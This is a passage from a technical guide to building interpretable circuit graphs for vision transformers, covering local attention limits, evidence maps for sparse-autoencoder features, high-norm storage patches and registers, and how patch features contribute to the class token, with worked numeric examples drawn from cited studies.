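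Mannes and colleagues show that the need for long edges depends on how a model receives positions. ViT-B/16 adds a position embedding to each patch once, at the input, so attention doesn't have to fetch the patch's position. About 20 of an autoencoder's 3,840 features cover the grid in bands of one or two rows or columns. Moving these features between patches of the same image lowered accuracy by 24 to 31 percentage points more than moving them to the same patch of another image.

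DINOv3 and other recent models use rotary embeddings instead, which rotate queries and keys in every layer by angles that depend on row and column. These encode only how far apart two patches are, so the model must infer absolute positions from the image border. At the fifth block, probes for row and column were right for 95–100% of border patches but only 14–56% of interior ones. With a limit of one patch per layer, information from the border would need six layers to reach the middle of the grid. Pruning by distance could therefore remove the source of a position feature in a rotary model but not in ViT-B/16.

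Some early features may need long edges for other reasons. One of Kim and colleagues' layer 3 features fires on the left side of objects. The model may need information from well beyond the neighbouring patches to respond to the left side of a truck that fills half the image. The circuit for this feature includes several position detectors and an error node, but does not give any distances.

### Heads that read from a fixed neighbour

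The most convenient kind of local head would always read from the same relative position, such as the patch directly to the left. *Transformed CNNs* (2021) describes such heads with two parameters, a centre of attention Δ and a locality strength α. For patches, the attention weights are

$$A_{q\leftarrow p} \;\propto\; \exp\left(-\alpha\,\lVert (r_p - r_q) - \Delta\rVert^2\right)$$

Away from the border, the patch at offset Δ gets 32% of the attention if α = 1 and 83% if α = 3. A head that reads almost only from the left-hand neighbour needs 14 × 13 = 182 edges between patches, compared with 1,600 for a 3 × 3 window.

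*Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?* (2021) proves that nine heads with relative position encodings, each reading from one position in the 3 × 3 block of patches, can reproduce any convolution with a kernel of up to 33 × 33 pixels when the patches are 16 pixels wide. Separate heads matter because a head applies the same value-output matrix to every patch it reads. A single head that averaged the left and right neighbours would write the same vector for an arch and a valley, whereas two heads with different matrices can write different vectors. ViT-B/16 has enough heads, with 12 per layer, but the proof doesn't show whether training produces heads that work this way.

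One hypothesis is that vision transformers build larger shapes in two stages, similar to induction circuits in language models. In an induction circuit, an early head records at each word which word came before it, and a later head uses this record to find what to copy. In the image version, an early head would look up the patches at fixed positions around a central patch, and a later head would gather their features at the central patch.

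This hypothesis is based on a single head in a ViT-B/32 that attends to the patches around the reading patch. Nobody has shown that this head passes on the neighbours' features for a later head to combine, and that second head is conjectural. The pattern is also less local than it looks, because a 3 × 3 block of patches in this model covers 96 of the image's 224 pixels in each direction. The second head may also be unnecessary. A head copies content from the patches it attends to, so the neighbours' features can reach the central patch in one step, and the next MLP can combine them there.

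*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* found heads in ViT-B/16 and DINOv2 whose attention scores come mainly from the positions of the two patches, which makes fixed-offset heads somewhat more plausible. But some of these heads' attention patterns are broad flows from left to right or top to bottom, not fixed offsets.

To look for fixed-offset heads, a builder can average each head's attention by relative position over many reading patches and images. A sharp peak that stays in place when the patch contents are shuffled indicates a fixed offset. The builder can then compare the heads' OV matches. If the head that reads from the left has a high match between rising lines and the arch feature, and the head that reads from the right has a high match between falling lines and the same feature, the model is probably using the arrangement of the lines.

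### Choosing and testing a limit

None of these studies removed long edges from a feature graph and checked the result, but their measurements suggest a procedure:

1. Run the model on a few thousand varied images. For each head, record how much attention falls within each distance, and set the class token aside.
2. Weight each distance by what the head actually copies. Multiply the attention weight by the length of the vector that the value-output path produces from the source patch, after subtracting that vector's average over the dataset.
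3. Choose the smallest window for each head that keeps, say, 95% of this weighted total. Leave heads without such a window unrestricted.
4. On new images, replace what each head copies from outside its window with the dataset average. Leave the other attention weights unchanged.
5. Compare the features in the next few layers with those of the intact model, one feature at a time, and then compare the logits.

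The window has to be set for each head because heads in the same layer can attend over very different distances. Suppose 8 of the 12 heads in a layer need 3 × 3 windows, 3 need 7 × 7 windows and 1 is global. These windows keep 8 × 1,600 + 3 × 7,396 + 38,416 = 73,404 of the 460,992 head-specific patch pairs, or 6.3 times fewer. If all 12 heads shared one window, it would have to include every pair to preserve the global head's long-range edges.

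Blocking the distant patches before the softmax in step 4 would be simpler, but it would also strengthen the short edges. If a head gives 0.8 of its attention to patches inside the window and 0.2 to patches outside, blocking the distant patches multiplies all the near weights by 1.25. The test would then measure the combined effect of removing the long edges and strengthening the short ones.

Step 5 checks individual features because an average can hide a serious failure. If 99 features keep their activation and the feature for the left side of objects drops to zero, the average falls by only 1%. A final test should also restrict all the heads together, since one head may compensate for the loss of a long edge in another.

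*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) replaced global attention with attention inside small windows at different layers of a ViT-Small. Accuracy on ImageNet fell, but a score for locating the object from its patches rose. The paper's explanation is that global attention spreads information about the object into background patches. This information helps classification, so a graph without long edges can look simpler but omit part of how the model computes its logits.

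### When distance is a poor guide

Some early heads attend to distant patches. *Objects as Addresses* follows one DINOv2 head position through the layers for a photograph of two cows. In layers 2 to 4, the patches of both cows attended preferentially to the border of the image. In this one scene, a small window would remove nearly everything those heads do. For some global heads, the graph can reduce the number of edges in a different way. In the global layers of the grown MAE model, attention depended little on which patch was reading. If all patches read with the same weights, the head adds the same vector to each of them, so the graph can replace the 38,416 edges between patches with one extra node that has 196 edges in and 196 edges out.

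Even when patches can connect directly only to nearby patches, information can travel from a distant patch to the class token in one layer and on to any other patch in the next. In Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues' grown DINOv3 models, patches attended most to the class token around layer 3, within the range where someone building a graph would want to limit edges to small windows. Register tokens can also relay information this way. The graph should keep all edges to and from the class and register tokens, and a test of long-range influence should include the paths through them.

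A head can attend strongly to a distant patch that contributes little information about the image. Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its patch attention to a neighbour and 0.4 to an attention sink ten patches away. Its mean distance is 4.6, but if the sink supplies nearly the same vector for every image, the graph can treat the head as local. Subtracting the average in step 2 corrects for this. Dropping edges one at a time because their weights are small can cause the opposite error, underestimating the influence of distant patches. A hundred distant patches with a weight of 0.005 each supply half of a head's attention, and if they all show sky, their combined contribution may determine whether a downstream feature fires.

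## Finding the image evidence behind a feature that fires elsewhere

The label of a per-patch node, such as "wheel feature, layer 6, row 9, column 4", gives the patch where the feature fires, which may not be the patch that contains the wheel. It is safe to assume the two match in the earliest layers, but by layer 10, after many attention blocks, a feature may fire at a patch of road because of a wheel five patches away. *SAP-ViT* (2026), which presents a classifier for medical images, similarly notes that a last-layer patch token that strongly influences the prediction may not lie over the region that supplied its information.

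Three locations can therefore differ for the same feature:

- the tokens where it fires;
- the input patches that make it fire, which are its evidence;
- the tokens that later read it.

The activation map shows where the feature fires, and the node's outgoing edges show where the model uses it, but neither shows the image evidence behind it. A source map isn't enough to identify that evidence either, because it covers only the patches of an earlier layer, which may already contain content from other parts of the image.

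### Causal Feature Explanation

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, proposed a method for finding the evidence, which they call Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE). It explains one activation at a time:

1. Choose a feature k, an image I and a token where the feature is strongly active. The activation $z_k$ at this token is the number to explain.
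2. Pass this number backwards as "relevance", first through the autoencoder's encoder to the token's vector, then through the transformer's layers. At each step, a method called AttnLRP divides the relevance among the inputs according to their contributions, with special rules for attention.
3. At the input, record how much relevance has reached each image patch p.

The result is the feature's effective receptive field (ERF) on this image:

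$$\mathrm{ERF}_k(I) = \{(p,\ A(p \mid z_k, I)) : p \in I\}$$

Here A is the relevance of patch p. The term "effective receptive field" comes from work on convolutional networks, where it means the region that influences a unit in practice. This region is usually much smaller than the one that could influence the unit. In a vision transformer, any patch could influence any token in a later layer, so only the effective receptive field is informative.

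One feature in the study, which the researchers named "despair", is most active on a patch of background floor. Its evidence map highlights spilled pills in another part of the image. Suppose the activation on the floor is 6.0, and the method attributes 2.7 of that to the pills, 2.1 to a frowning face, 0.3 to the floor patch and 0.9 to everything else. The floor patch then accounts for only 5% of the activation that a heat map would show there.

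Han and colleagues write that this feature fires only when the pills and the frowning face occur together. An evidence map can't establish this, because it could look the same if each contributed independently. A builder can test the claim by covering one of them at a time. If covering the pills lowers the activation from 6.0 to about 3.3, the two contributions add up. If covering either one lowers the activation to almost zero, the feature needs both.

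A follow-up paper, *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026), shows how much an evidence map can help with naming a feature. One layer 22 feature fires at seemingly arbitrary patches, but its evidence is three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third, so the researchers named it "three". The paper also builds a graph between layers, with each node labeled by its evidence map.

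AttnLRP produces a score for every number in a token's vector, and the follow-up takes the length of the vector of scores as the patch's single score. A length is never negative, so a patch that suppresses the feature looks the same as one that supports it. Adding up the scores instead would keep the sign.

### How reliable the evidence maps are

Han and colleagues tested their maps on CLIP ViT-L/14, a 24-layer model, using a separate autoencoder for each layer, each trained on 500 million patches from ImageNet. They started with a blank image, inserted the original patches one by one in order of importance, and measured how quickly the feature's activation recovered. They compared the evidence map's order with the activation map's.

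The evidence maps generally recovered the activation faster across layers. AttnLRP did best, followed closely by Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one. The evidence map gave a modest improvement even for features that fire in the same place as their evidence.

This shows that the highlighted patches effectively activate the feature on a mostly blank image, but not that the feature needs them in the full image. The follow-up uses more cautious wording, keeping the abbreviation but renaming the method "Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation" and calling the evidence "attributional" where the original called it causal.

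To estimate how common non-local features are, Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand and flagged those whose most active patches didn't match their evidence maps. The flagged share was highest at layer 22, at about 14%. Below layer 9, all the flagged features fire only at the class token.

These figures are rough. The researchers acknowledge that the labels are subjective, and with 100 features, sampling error alone means the true rate at layer 22 could be anywhere from 9% to 22%. An early layer with no non-local patch features among the 100 could still have a true rate of up to about 3%. The first 100 features may also be unrepresentative. The study used Matryoshka autoencoders, which train the earliest features to reconstruct the input without the later ones, so the earliest tend to be more general. The rise with depth is more trustworthy than any single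 percentage, since deeper layers come after more rounds of attention between patches.

### High-norm patches and register tokens

Some patches have misleading labels because the model uses them as storage. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports that 2.37% of patch tokens in the largest DINOv2 model have a norm (vector length) above 150, while most lie below 100. These outliers appear around layer 15 of 40, mostly on patches that look like their neighbours, such as uniform background.

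The researchers trained simple classifiers on single tokens to find out what they contain. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Predict from one token | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch |
|---|---|---|
| Its position in the image | 41.7 | 22.8 |
| The type of aircraft shown | 17.1 | 79.1 |
| The type of car shown | 10.8 | 85.2 |
| The ImageNet class | 65.8 | 69.0 |

A high-norm patch loses much of the information about its own part of the image and gains information about the whole image. In a circuit graph, an aircraft feature could therefore appear at a patch that shows only sky.

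Darcet and colleagues fix this by training the model with a few register tokens, which it discards at the end. The high-norm patches then disappear. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) confirmed most of these findings but found outliers in smaller models too, including OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-S. They also found patches in DINOv2-L that attract a lot of attention despite having ordinary norms. A builder looking for storage patches should therefore check incoming attention as well as norms.

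The location of the storage patch is largely arbitrary. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the outliers in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 to fewer than ten neurons in one MLP block. They could move the outliers anywhere, even into the shape of a heart, by copying the highest activation of such neurons to a chosen patch and setting the neurons to zero elsewhere.

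They could also move the outliers out of the image and into an extra token added after training. The model's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3%, whereas switching the neurons off lowered it by about 20%. A graph builder can therefore give the stored information a node with no patch label, without retraining the model. The graph then describes the edited model, so it is worth checking that the features and logits of interest haven't changed. One extra token may not be enough for every encoder. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found the problem much more severe in SigLIP2, a newer image encoder trained with captions, which needed a second pass of the procedure on the already edited model.

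### Detecting unstable positions automatically

*Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) uses the arbitrary positions to find affected features without manual inspection. The method takes two crops of the same image, with the second shifted by one patch horizontally and vertically from the first. For ViT-B/16, the crops share 13 × 13 patches with identical pixels. A feature that responds to local content should fire at the same shared patches in both crops.

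The researchers scale each activation map to sum to one and compute the earth mover's distance between the two maps, which is the average distance activation has to move to turn one map into the other. They divide this distance by the diagonal of the shared region, 18.4 patch widths, and average the result over the five images that activate the feature most. If a feature has only one active patch and it shifts five patches to the side in all five images, the score is 5 / 18.4 = 0.27. For CLIP-B/16, Ro and colleagues count scores above 0.14 (an average shift of about 2.6 patches) as high.

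| Model | Features with a high score in the last layer | Share of all features |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 7,247 | 29% |
| CLIP-L/14 | 4,881 | 15% |
| CLIP-L/14 at 336 pixels | 10,445 | 32% |

The high-scoring features fire mainly on outlier tokens. In CLIP-B/16, their average activation as a group was 83.5 on outliers and 1.7 on other patches.

The 15% for CLIP-L/14 is close to the 14% that Han and colleagues found at layer 22 of a similar model, but the two figures measure different things. The crop test detects features whose positions are unstable when the crop shifts. It would miss a feature that always fires two patches to the left of its evidence, because that feature's position is stable. The test is therefore a quick first filter, and a low score doesn't show that the patch label is right.

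### Disagreement about what the outliers store

In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) dispute the claim that outliers mainly store information about the whole image. They trained separate autoencoders on the register tokens and the highest-norm patches of small DINOv2 models. The register features seemed to represent objects and other high-level content, and the outlier features texture and background. Removing the five most active register features reduced how similar the model's representations were to the originals by 48.17%, compared with 0.31% for outlier features.

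There are good reasons to doubt that this overturns the earlier result. The researchers named each feature by having a language model describe the image patches where the feature fires most strongly. Outliers tend to lie on plain background, so this procedure will produce descriptions of background regardless of what the token stores. A second check, which compared the activations with text in CLIP's representation space, agreed with the descriptions. However, the researchers studied the top 2.37% of patches by norm in the small DINOv2 model, where Baxevanakis and colleagues found no real outliers, so these patches may not be the kind of token that Darcet and colleagues studied.

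The 48.17% is also weak evidence about particular features, because removing the five least active register features had almost the same effect, at 47.05%. The experiment does suggest that the model depends heavily on its registers, so a graph should include them.

Even with registers, some of the remaining patch labels are unreliable. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* found the patch whose final vector is most similar to the class token and checked whether it lay inside the box around the object. It did in 42.7% of images for a standard vision transformer and 41.5% for one with registers, even though the high norms had disappeared. ResNet, a convolutional network, scored 68.4% on the equivalent test.

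In another experiment on a ViT-B/16, the researchers covered the image patches whose tokens were most similar to the class token. They could cover more than half of the image without reducing accuracy. The tokens at those patches contained information about the class, but that information had not come from the pixels there.

### Features that fire everywhere except on the object

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) found features in DINOv2-B with four registers that fire away from their image evidence in a more regular pattern. They trained an autoencoder with 32,000 features and ranked the features by importance for each ImageNet class. For several classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, the top three included what they call an "Elsewhere" feature. This feature fires across the image except on the animal, and stops firing when the animal is removed.

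To locate the evidence, Fel and colleagues used RISE, a method that hides random parts of the image and measures the activation f each time. The score of location i is the average activation over all random masks m that leave it visible:

$$\Gamma_i = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x \odot m) \mid m_i = 1\right]$$

If the activation averages 3.0 when the rabbit's head is visible and 1.2 when a given patch of grass is visible, the head gets the higher score. In explanations that each used 8,000 masked images, the animal consistently scored highest, although the feature doesn't fire there.

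Fel and colleagues interpret such a feature as "the object exists, but not at this patch". They suggest it helps because the classifier on top of DINOv2 takes as input the average of all patch tokens together with the class token. Evidence for "rabbit" in the surrounding patches remains if something hides part of the animal. That explanation is plausible but untested. The published maps are only examples, so they don't show how many classes have such a feature.

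This is the most dangerous kind of wrong label in a graph. Suppose an "Elsewhere" feature for rabbits fires on the grass around a rabbit and has a strong edge to the class "rabbit". A reader who sees only the activation map will conclude that the model relies on grass, and may try to fix a fault the model doesn't have. The crop test doesn't reveal the error, because a feature that covers most of the image hardly changes when the crop moves by one patch.

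The same autoencoder has hundreds of features that fire only on registers. They respond to properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur and artistic style, and no patch label would make sense for them. These features differ from the object-like register features that Varma and colleagues describe, perhaps because the two groups studied models of different sizes.

### Which maps to attach to a node

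Each node should carry an activation map and an evidence map. To compare them automatically, a builder can use a rule from Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, who define the area where a feature fires as the smallest set of patches that holds at least 80% of its activation, with a minimum of four patches. Call this set S, and measure how much of the evidence lies inside it:

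$$\text{local share} = \frac{\sum_{p \in S} |A(p)|}{\sum_{p} |A(p)|}$$

A wheel feature with 85% of its evidence on the wheel has a local share of 0.85. If S for the "despair" feature covers four floor patches that hold 10% of the evidence, its local share is 0.10. The cut-off is a matter of judgement, but nodes with a local share below 0.5 are worth a closer look.

Before changing a label, the builder should cover the two regions separately, ideally with plausible background. If covering the pills lowers the activation from 6.0 to 0.4 and covering the floor lowers it only to 5.7, the evidence map is right. The change to the graph then depends on the pattern:

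| Evidence | Activation | Change to the graph |
|---|---|---|
| At the patches where the feature fires | Stays in place when the crop shifts | None |
| In another region | Stays in place when the crop shifts | Add the evidence region to the label |
| On an object or across the image | Jumps between high-norm patches | Merge these patches into one storage node without a position |
| On an object | Everywhere around the object | Use one node for the surrounding patches, named after the object |
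| Anywhere | Only on the class token or a register | Show the evidence map alone |

The node should keep its edges at the token where the feature fires, whatever its label. Suppose a later token attends to the floor patch with weight 0.3 and to the pills with weight 0.02, and the OV match is 0.5. The edge from the "despair" feature on the floor is 6.0 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.9. Moving the node to the pills would change the edge to 6.0 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.06, which describes a transfer that did not happen.

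Evidence maps can also reveal mistakes elsewhere in the graph. If the graph includes only attention between neighbouring patches in the first three blocks, the evidence for a feature after the third block should lie within three patches of where the feature fires. If there is evidence six patches away, this limit has removed an edge the model uses, unless the information travelled through the class token or a register.

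The amount of computation is manageable after pruning. With AttnLRP, a graph of 300 nodes needs 300 backward passes. RISE needs 8,000 forward passes, but each pass gives the activations of all features for one masked image, so the same passes can be used for every node. A pooled node also needs only one AttnLRP pass if the builder explains the sum of its activations, though this combines the evidence for two separate wheels into a single map.

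Even a correct evidence map doesn't show which property of a region matters. For example, a wheel's red paint and round shape occupy the same patches. Gu and colleagues address this by strengthening or weakening a feature and turning the changed patch tokens back into an image. They tested whether such images helped a language model predict which of two photographs activates a feature more. Adding the images to examples of strong activation raised accuracy for DINOv3 from 66.3% to 68.2% on bird photographs but lowered it from 74.7% to 71.4% on ImageNet. Their test excluded features with more than 20% of their activation on the background, so it provides little evidence about "Elsewhere" features or storage patches.

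## Tracing how patch features reach the class token

In models such as ViT-B/16, the classifier uses only the class token. Each attention head adds information from each patch to this token, and the token's final value is the exact sum of these contributions.

### The final value as a sum

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, wrote out this sum for CLIP. Leaving out constant biases, it is

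$$z^{L}_{\mathrm{cls}} = z^{0}_{\mathrm{cls}} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{p} A^{\ell,h}_{\mathrm{cls}\leftarrow p}\,W^{\ell,h}_{\mathrm{OV}}\,\hat z^{\,\ell-1}_{p} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}_{\mathrm{cls}}$$

Here p runs over all tokens, ẑ is a token's vector after layer normalization, and the last sum is over what each MLP adds at the class token. For ViT-B/16, this gives 12 × 12 × 197 = 28,368 attention terms, 12 MLP terms and the starting value.

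A term's contribution to a class's logit is its dot product with that class's weight vector. CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so the vector for a phrase such as "a photo of a truck" replaces the weight vector. The divisor of the final layer normalization must stay fixed at its value for the image. Summing the contributions over layers and heads gives one number per patch, and summing over layers and patches gives one number per head position. Summing over patches alone is more useful and gives one number for each head in each layer.

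To find out which terms matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced them with their averages over ImageNet images. Replacing all the MLP terms lowered the accuracy of a CLIP ViT-B/16 only from 70.2% to 67.0%. Replacing the attention terms of all but the last four layers also made little difference. But these replacements change only what a block adds directly to the output. Later blocks still receive the original values, so an early layer can still have a large effect through them.

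The per-patch numbers locate objects fairly well. On 4,276 ImageNet images with outlined objects, they correctly classified 75.2% of pixels as object or background, compared with 65.7% for raw attention weights. The researchers used the per-head numbers to remove a misleading cue from a dataset that shows some water birds on land and some land birds on water. In a CLIP ViT-L/14, averaging out the heads that respond to places raised accuracy on the worst-classified group from 47.7% to 72.9%. Averaging out ten random heads gave 57.7% in the best of five trials. For ViT-B/16, the advantage over random heads was only about five percentage points.

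*TraceCLIP* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same terms to find where CLIP represents the content of single patches. For each patch, it sums what all heads in one block copy from that patch to the class token, then compares the sum with text vectors for object categories. The table gives the results for ViT-B/16 on photographs with boxes around the objects.

| Vector compared with the text | Correct category for a boxed object | Best-matching patch lies in the box |
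|---|---|---|
| Final patch token | 11.3% | 19.9% |
| Contribution to the class token, last block | 43.1% | 65.7% |
| Contribution, second-to-last block | 37.0% | 62.7% |
| Contribution, third-to-last block | 25.5% | 60.9% |
| Contribution, fourth-to-last block | 7.9% | 38.4% |

The final patch tokens probably do badly because CLIP doesn't use them. After the last attention block, the output depends only on the class token, and training never compares the patch tokens with text. A graph therefore needs no patch nodes after that block. With 196 patch tokens and 32 active features per token, this removes 6,272 nodes that can't affect the output.

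The sum applies to any plain vision transformer. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) notes that it doesn't apply directly to models with window, grid or block attention, which need their own decomposition.

### Direct reads and longer routes

A patch feature can reach the class token in one attention step, when a head of the class token attends to its patch, or by way of other patches. The direct reads of feature i are easy to compute:

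$$\phi_i = \sum_{\ell'>\ell}\sum_{h}\sum_{p} a_i(p)\,A^{\ell',h}_{\mathrm{cls}\leftarrow p}\left(w_c^\top W^{\ell',h}_{\mathrm{OV}}\,d_i\right)$$

This is the edge formula for two patches, with the class token replacing the receiving patch and the class's weight vector $w_c$ replacing the encoder vector. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) applied it to single MLP neurons without fixing a class. They call the result a second-order effect because a neuron's first-order effect is what it adds directly to the class token.

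In CLIP ViT-B/32, these effects are largest for neurons in MLPs 8 to 10 (counting from zero), just before the attention blocks that contribute most to the output. A neuron's effect is significant in fewer than 2% of images, so averaging its direct reads over a dataset would hide most of its effect.

The formula covers only one attention step. If a wheel feature has activation 2 at patch p, the class token attends to p with weight 0.1, and the OV match with the class "truck" is 1.0, the direct read contributes 2 × 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.2. If an earlier head has also copied the wheel feature to a road patch r with weight 0.3, the class token attends to r with weight 0.5, and the combined match through both OV matrices is 1.2, this route contributes 2 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.36.

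The sum over layers, heads and patches assigns the 0.36 to patch r because the class token read it from there. A map of the sum is therefore brighter at the road than at the wheel.

Two backward passes can separate the routes:

1. Start from the logit, with attention, normalization and MLP outputs frozen. This gives the wheel feature's total effect through attention, 0.56.
2. Repeat the pass, but set to zero every attention weight with which a patch reads from another token. Only direct reads remain, including those after a patch has attended to itself. This gives 0.20.

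The difference, 0.36, came through longer routes. In ViT-B/16, a patch feature in the MLP of layer 9 can reach the class token at the output by 3 × 12 = 36 direct routes through one head, and by 84,240 routes through two heads and one other patch. Most of these longer routes probably carry almost nothing, but their sum can still be large.

Both passes leave out routes through later features, such as a truck feature at the class token. Those features get their own nodes and edges. In CLIP, such a class-token node may matter more for where it directs the class token's attention in later layers than for what it adds to the output. A graph with frozen attention doesn't show this effect on attention.

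Frozen effects can also overstate what would happen if a feature disappeared. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt tested this on all the neurons in MLP 9. ImageNet accuracy was 29.6% when they replaced only the neurons' second-order contributions with averages, but 52.3% when they replaced the activations themselves and let the rest of the model respond. They attribute the difference to self-repair, in which later parts of the model compensate for the missing neurons. Deleting a feature may therefore have little effect even if its contribution in the graph is large.

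### Contributions that are small one by one

In a photograph of a dog on grass, four patches on the dog's head might contribute 0.25 each to the logit, for a total of 1.0, while 150 background patches contribute 0.01 each, for a total of 1.5. If the person building the graph deletes every contribution below 0.05, only the four head patches remain. The pruned graph then accounts for only 1.0 of the 2.5 logits and includes only the dog's head as evidence, although the background contributed more.

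Keeping the largest contributions until they reach 90% of the total avoids this mistake, but the graph then needs 129 patches, 4 on the head and 125 from the background. It is better to merge the background contributions into one edge labelled "150 patches, 1.5" before applying the threshold. Since positive and negative contributions can cancel in a merged edge, the label should also give the sum of their absolute values. Anything still below the threshold can go into a remainder node, so that the contributions in the graph add up to the logit.

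How much of the 1.5 is evidence for "dog" depends on the baseline. If the background patches contribute 1.4 in an average image, only 0.1 is specific to this one. The plain sum uses a baseline of zero, so it counts the full 1.5, while replacing terms with their averages, as in the ablation tests on CLIP, counts only the 0.1. A second correction, which Gandelsman and colleagues used for their heat maps, subtracts the average contribution over all classes to remove whatever raises every class equally.

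A fixed threshold may also remove more from some blocks than from others. In Liu and colleagues' examples, the contributions to the class token respond to the object's name in a small area in the last block, but over much of the image in earlier blocks. If the contributions to a class logit spread out in the same way, a threshold per patch will mostly delete contributions from the earlier blocks.

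### Models that read the patches

Some models have no class token, or use it together with the patches. *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token* (2026) places the final class token and the average of the N final patch tokens end to end, and trains a classifier on the result. The logit of class c is then

$$m_c = w_c^\top z_{\mathrm{cls}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p} v_c^\top z_p + b_c$$

where $w_c$ and $v_c$ are the two halves of the class's weight vector. The first term splits up as before. In the second, every patch feature contributes directly, without any attention step, and a model that only averages patches has just this term.

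In models that average over patches, each patch's contribution is usually small. A wheel feature with activation 8 at 12 of 196 patches and a match of 0.5 with $v_c$ contributes 8 × 0.5 / 196 = 0.02 at each of those patches and 0.24 in total. A threshold of 0.05 per patch would remove it from the graph. The last block's patch features also belong in these models' graphs, because the classifier uses them.

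SigLIP 2 has no class token and uses an attention pooling head instead. A circuit graph can include this head as another attention block, with a learned query in place of the class token. With the pooling weights frozen, each patch's contribution is its pooling weight times the OV match. The query is the same for every image, so explaining the pooling weights requires features only on the key side. If an MLP follows the pooling step, it needs a transcoder or an error node, as any other MLP does.

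Features can still take longer routes through other patches when a model predicts directly from patch tokens. *SAP-ViT* predicts only from the final patch tokens and adds up their contributions, so each token has an exact share of the prediction. Because attention in earlier layers has already mixed information between patches, the model includes a separate module that maps these shares back to the input.

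### Scoring patch features for a class

A builder who wants a list of candidate features before computing any edges can count where they fire. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, did this with PatchSAE, an autoencoder with 49,152 features that they trained on all tokens of CLIP ViT-B/16, one layer before the last. A feature's score for an image is the number of tokens where its activation exceeds a small threshold τ, and its score for a class is the sum over that class's images:

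$$a_{\mathrm{image}}[s] = \sum_{j}\mathbb{1}\left(h_j[s] > \tau\right), \qquad a_{\mathrm{class}}[s] = \sum_{\mathrm{images}} a_{\mathrm{image}}[s]$$

The count ignores both the strength of a feature and its effect on the class, so it favours features that cover large areas.

Lim and colleagues checked the counts by switching features off. With all features on, the reconstruction classified 64.8% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 68.3% for the original model. Switching off the top features of each class lowered accuracy sharply, while switching off random features had little effect until many were off. The top features therefore include some that the model needs. But the researchers switched features off in the class token as well as the patches, so the test can't show whether the missing information would have come from patches in the last block or was already in the class token.

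The same paper also shows why a list of features is not enough. Adapting CLIP to new datasets with a few learned input tokens raised accuracy on half of a set of flower classes from 56.3% to 88.1%, while the top features for each class barely changed. The researchers conclude that adaptation mainly changes how features map to classes, though part of the change may be in the text encoder, which also receives learned tokens. The graphs of two models can therefore have nearly the same nodes but different edges.

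A gradient adds the missing information about effect. Šula (2026), in *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, scores patch p by

$$s_p = \sum_k f_k(p)\,\left(d_k^\top g_p\right)$$

where $f_k(p)$ is the activation of feature k, $d_k$ its decoder vector and $g_p$ the gradient of the class's logit at the patch. For example, an eye feature with activation 3 and a projected gradient of 0.2 adds 0.6. A grass feature with activation 4 and a projected gradient of −0.05 subtracts 0.2, for a score of 0.4. The gradient includes every route from the patch to the output, direct or not.

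Šula normalizes the scores and uses each as a factor that strengthens or weakens its patch in TransMM, an existing method that combines attention weights with their gradients, rather than using the scores as a separate map. The class token's factor stays at 1. The table shows SaCo, a coefficient between −1 and 1 that is high if patches with higher scores affect the prediction more.

| Test images | TransMM | With feature scores | With shuffled decoder vectors |
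|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.459 | 0.507 | 0.434 |
| Endoscopy | 0.504 | 0.656 | 0.567 |
| ImageNet | 0.250 | 0.337 | 0.242 |

Šula interprets the last column as evidence that the meaning of the features matters, but the formula suggests a simpler explanation. The sum of $f_k(p)\,d_k$ over all features is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the patch, apart from a constant, so $s_p$ is the gradient times the reconstructed vector. Shuffling the decoder vectors destroys the reconstruction, so the scores would get worse even if no single feature meant anything. Comparing the scores with the gradient times the original vector would show whether the autoencoder contributes anything to the map. For a circuit graph, the separate terms are more useful than their sum because they show which features at a patch raise the logit and which lower it.

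### From a class-token feature back to patches

The target of a graph can also be a single feature at the class token. Gu and colleagues trace such features in DINOv3, as part of their method of editing features and turning the result back into an image. They use two autoencoders, one with 4,096 features for the final class token and one with 16,384 features for the patch tokens that enter the last block. For class-token feature c with activation $y_c$, the method works as follows:

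1. Compute the gradient of $y_c$ at each patch, $g_p = \nabla_{h_p} y_c$, where $h_p$ is the patch's vector. Keep the smallest set of patches P that holds 80% of the total gradient length.
2. Project the gradient onto the decoder vector $w_k$ of each patch feature. The result, $q_{p,k} = g_p^\top w_k$, measures how much $y_c$ would rise per unit of feature k at patch p.
3. Multiply by the feature's activation $z_{p,k}$ and add up the absolute values over the patches:

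$$\sigma_k = \sum_{p \in P}\left|z_{p,k}\,q_{p,k}\right|$$

4. Take the K features with the highest scores. At each patch in P, combine their decoder vectors, weighted by $q_{p,k}$, into one direction.
5. Move the patch vectors along this direction, run the last block and decode the patches into an image.

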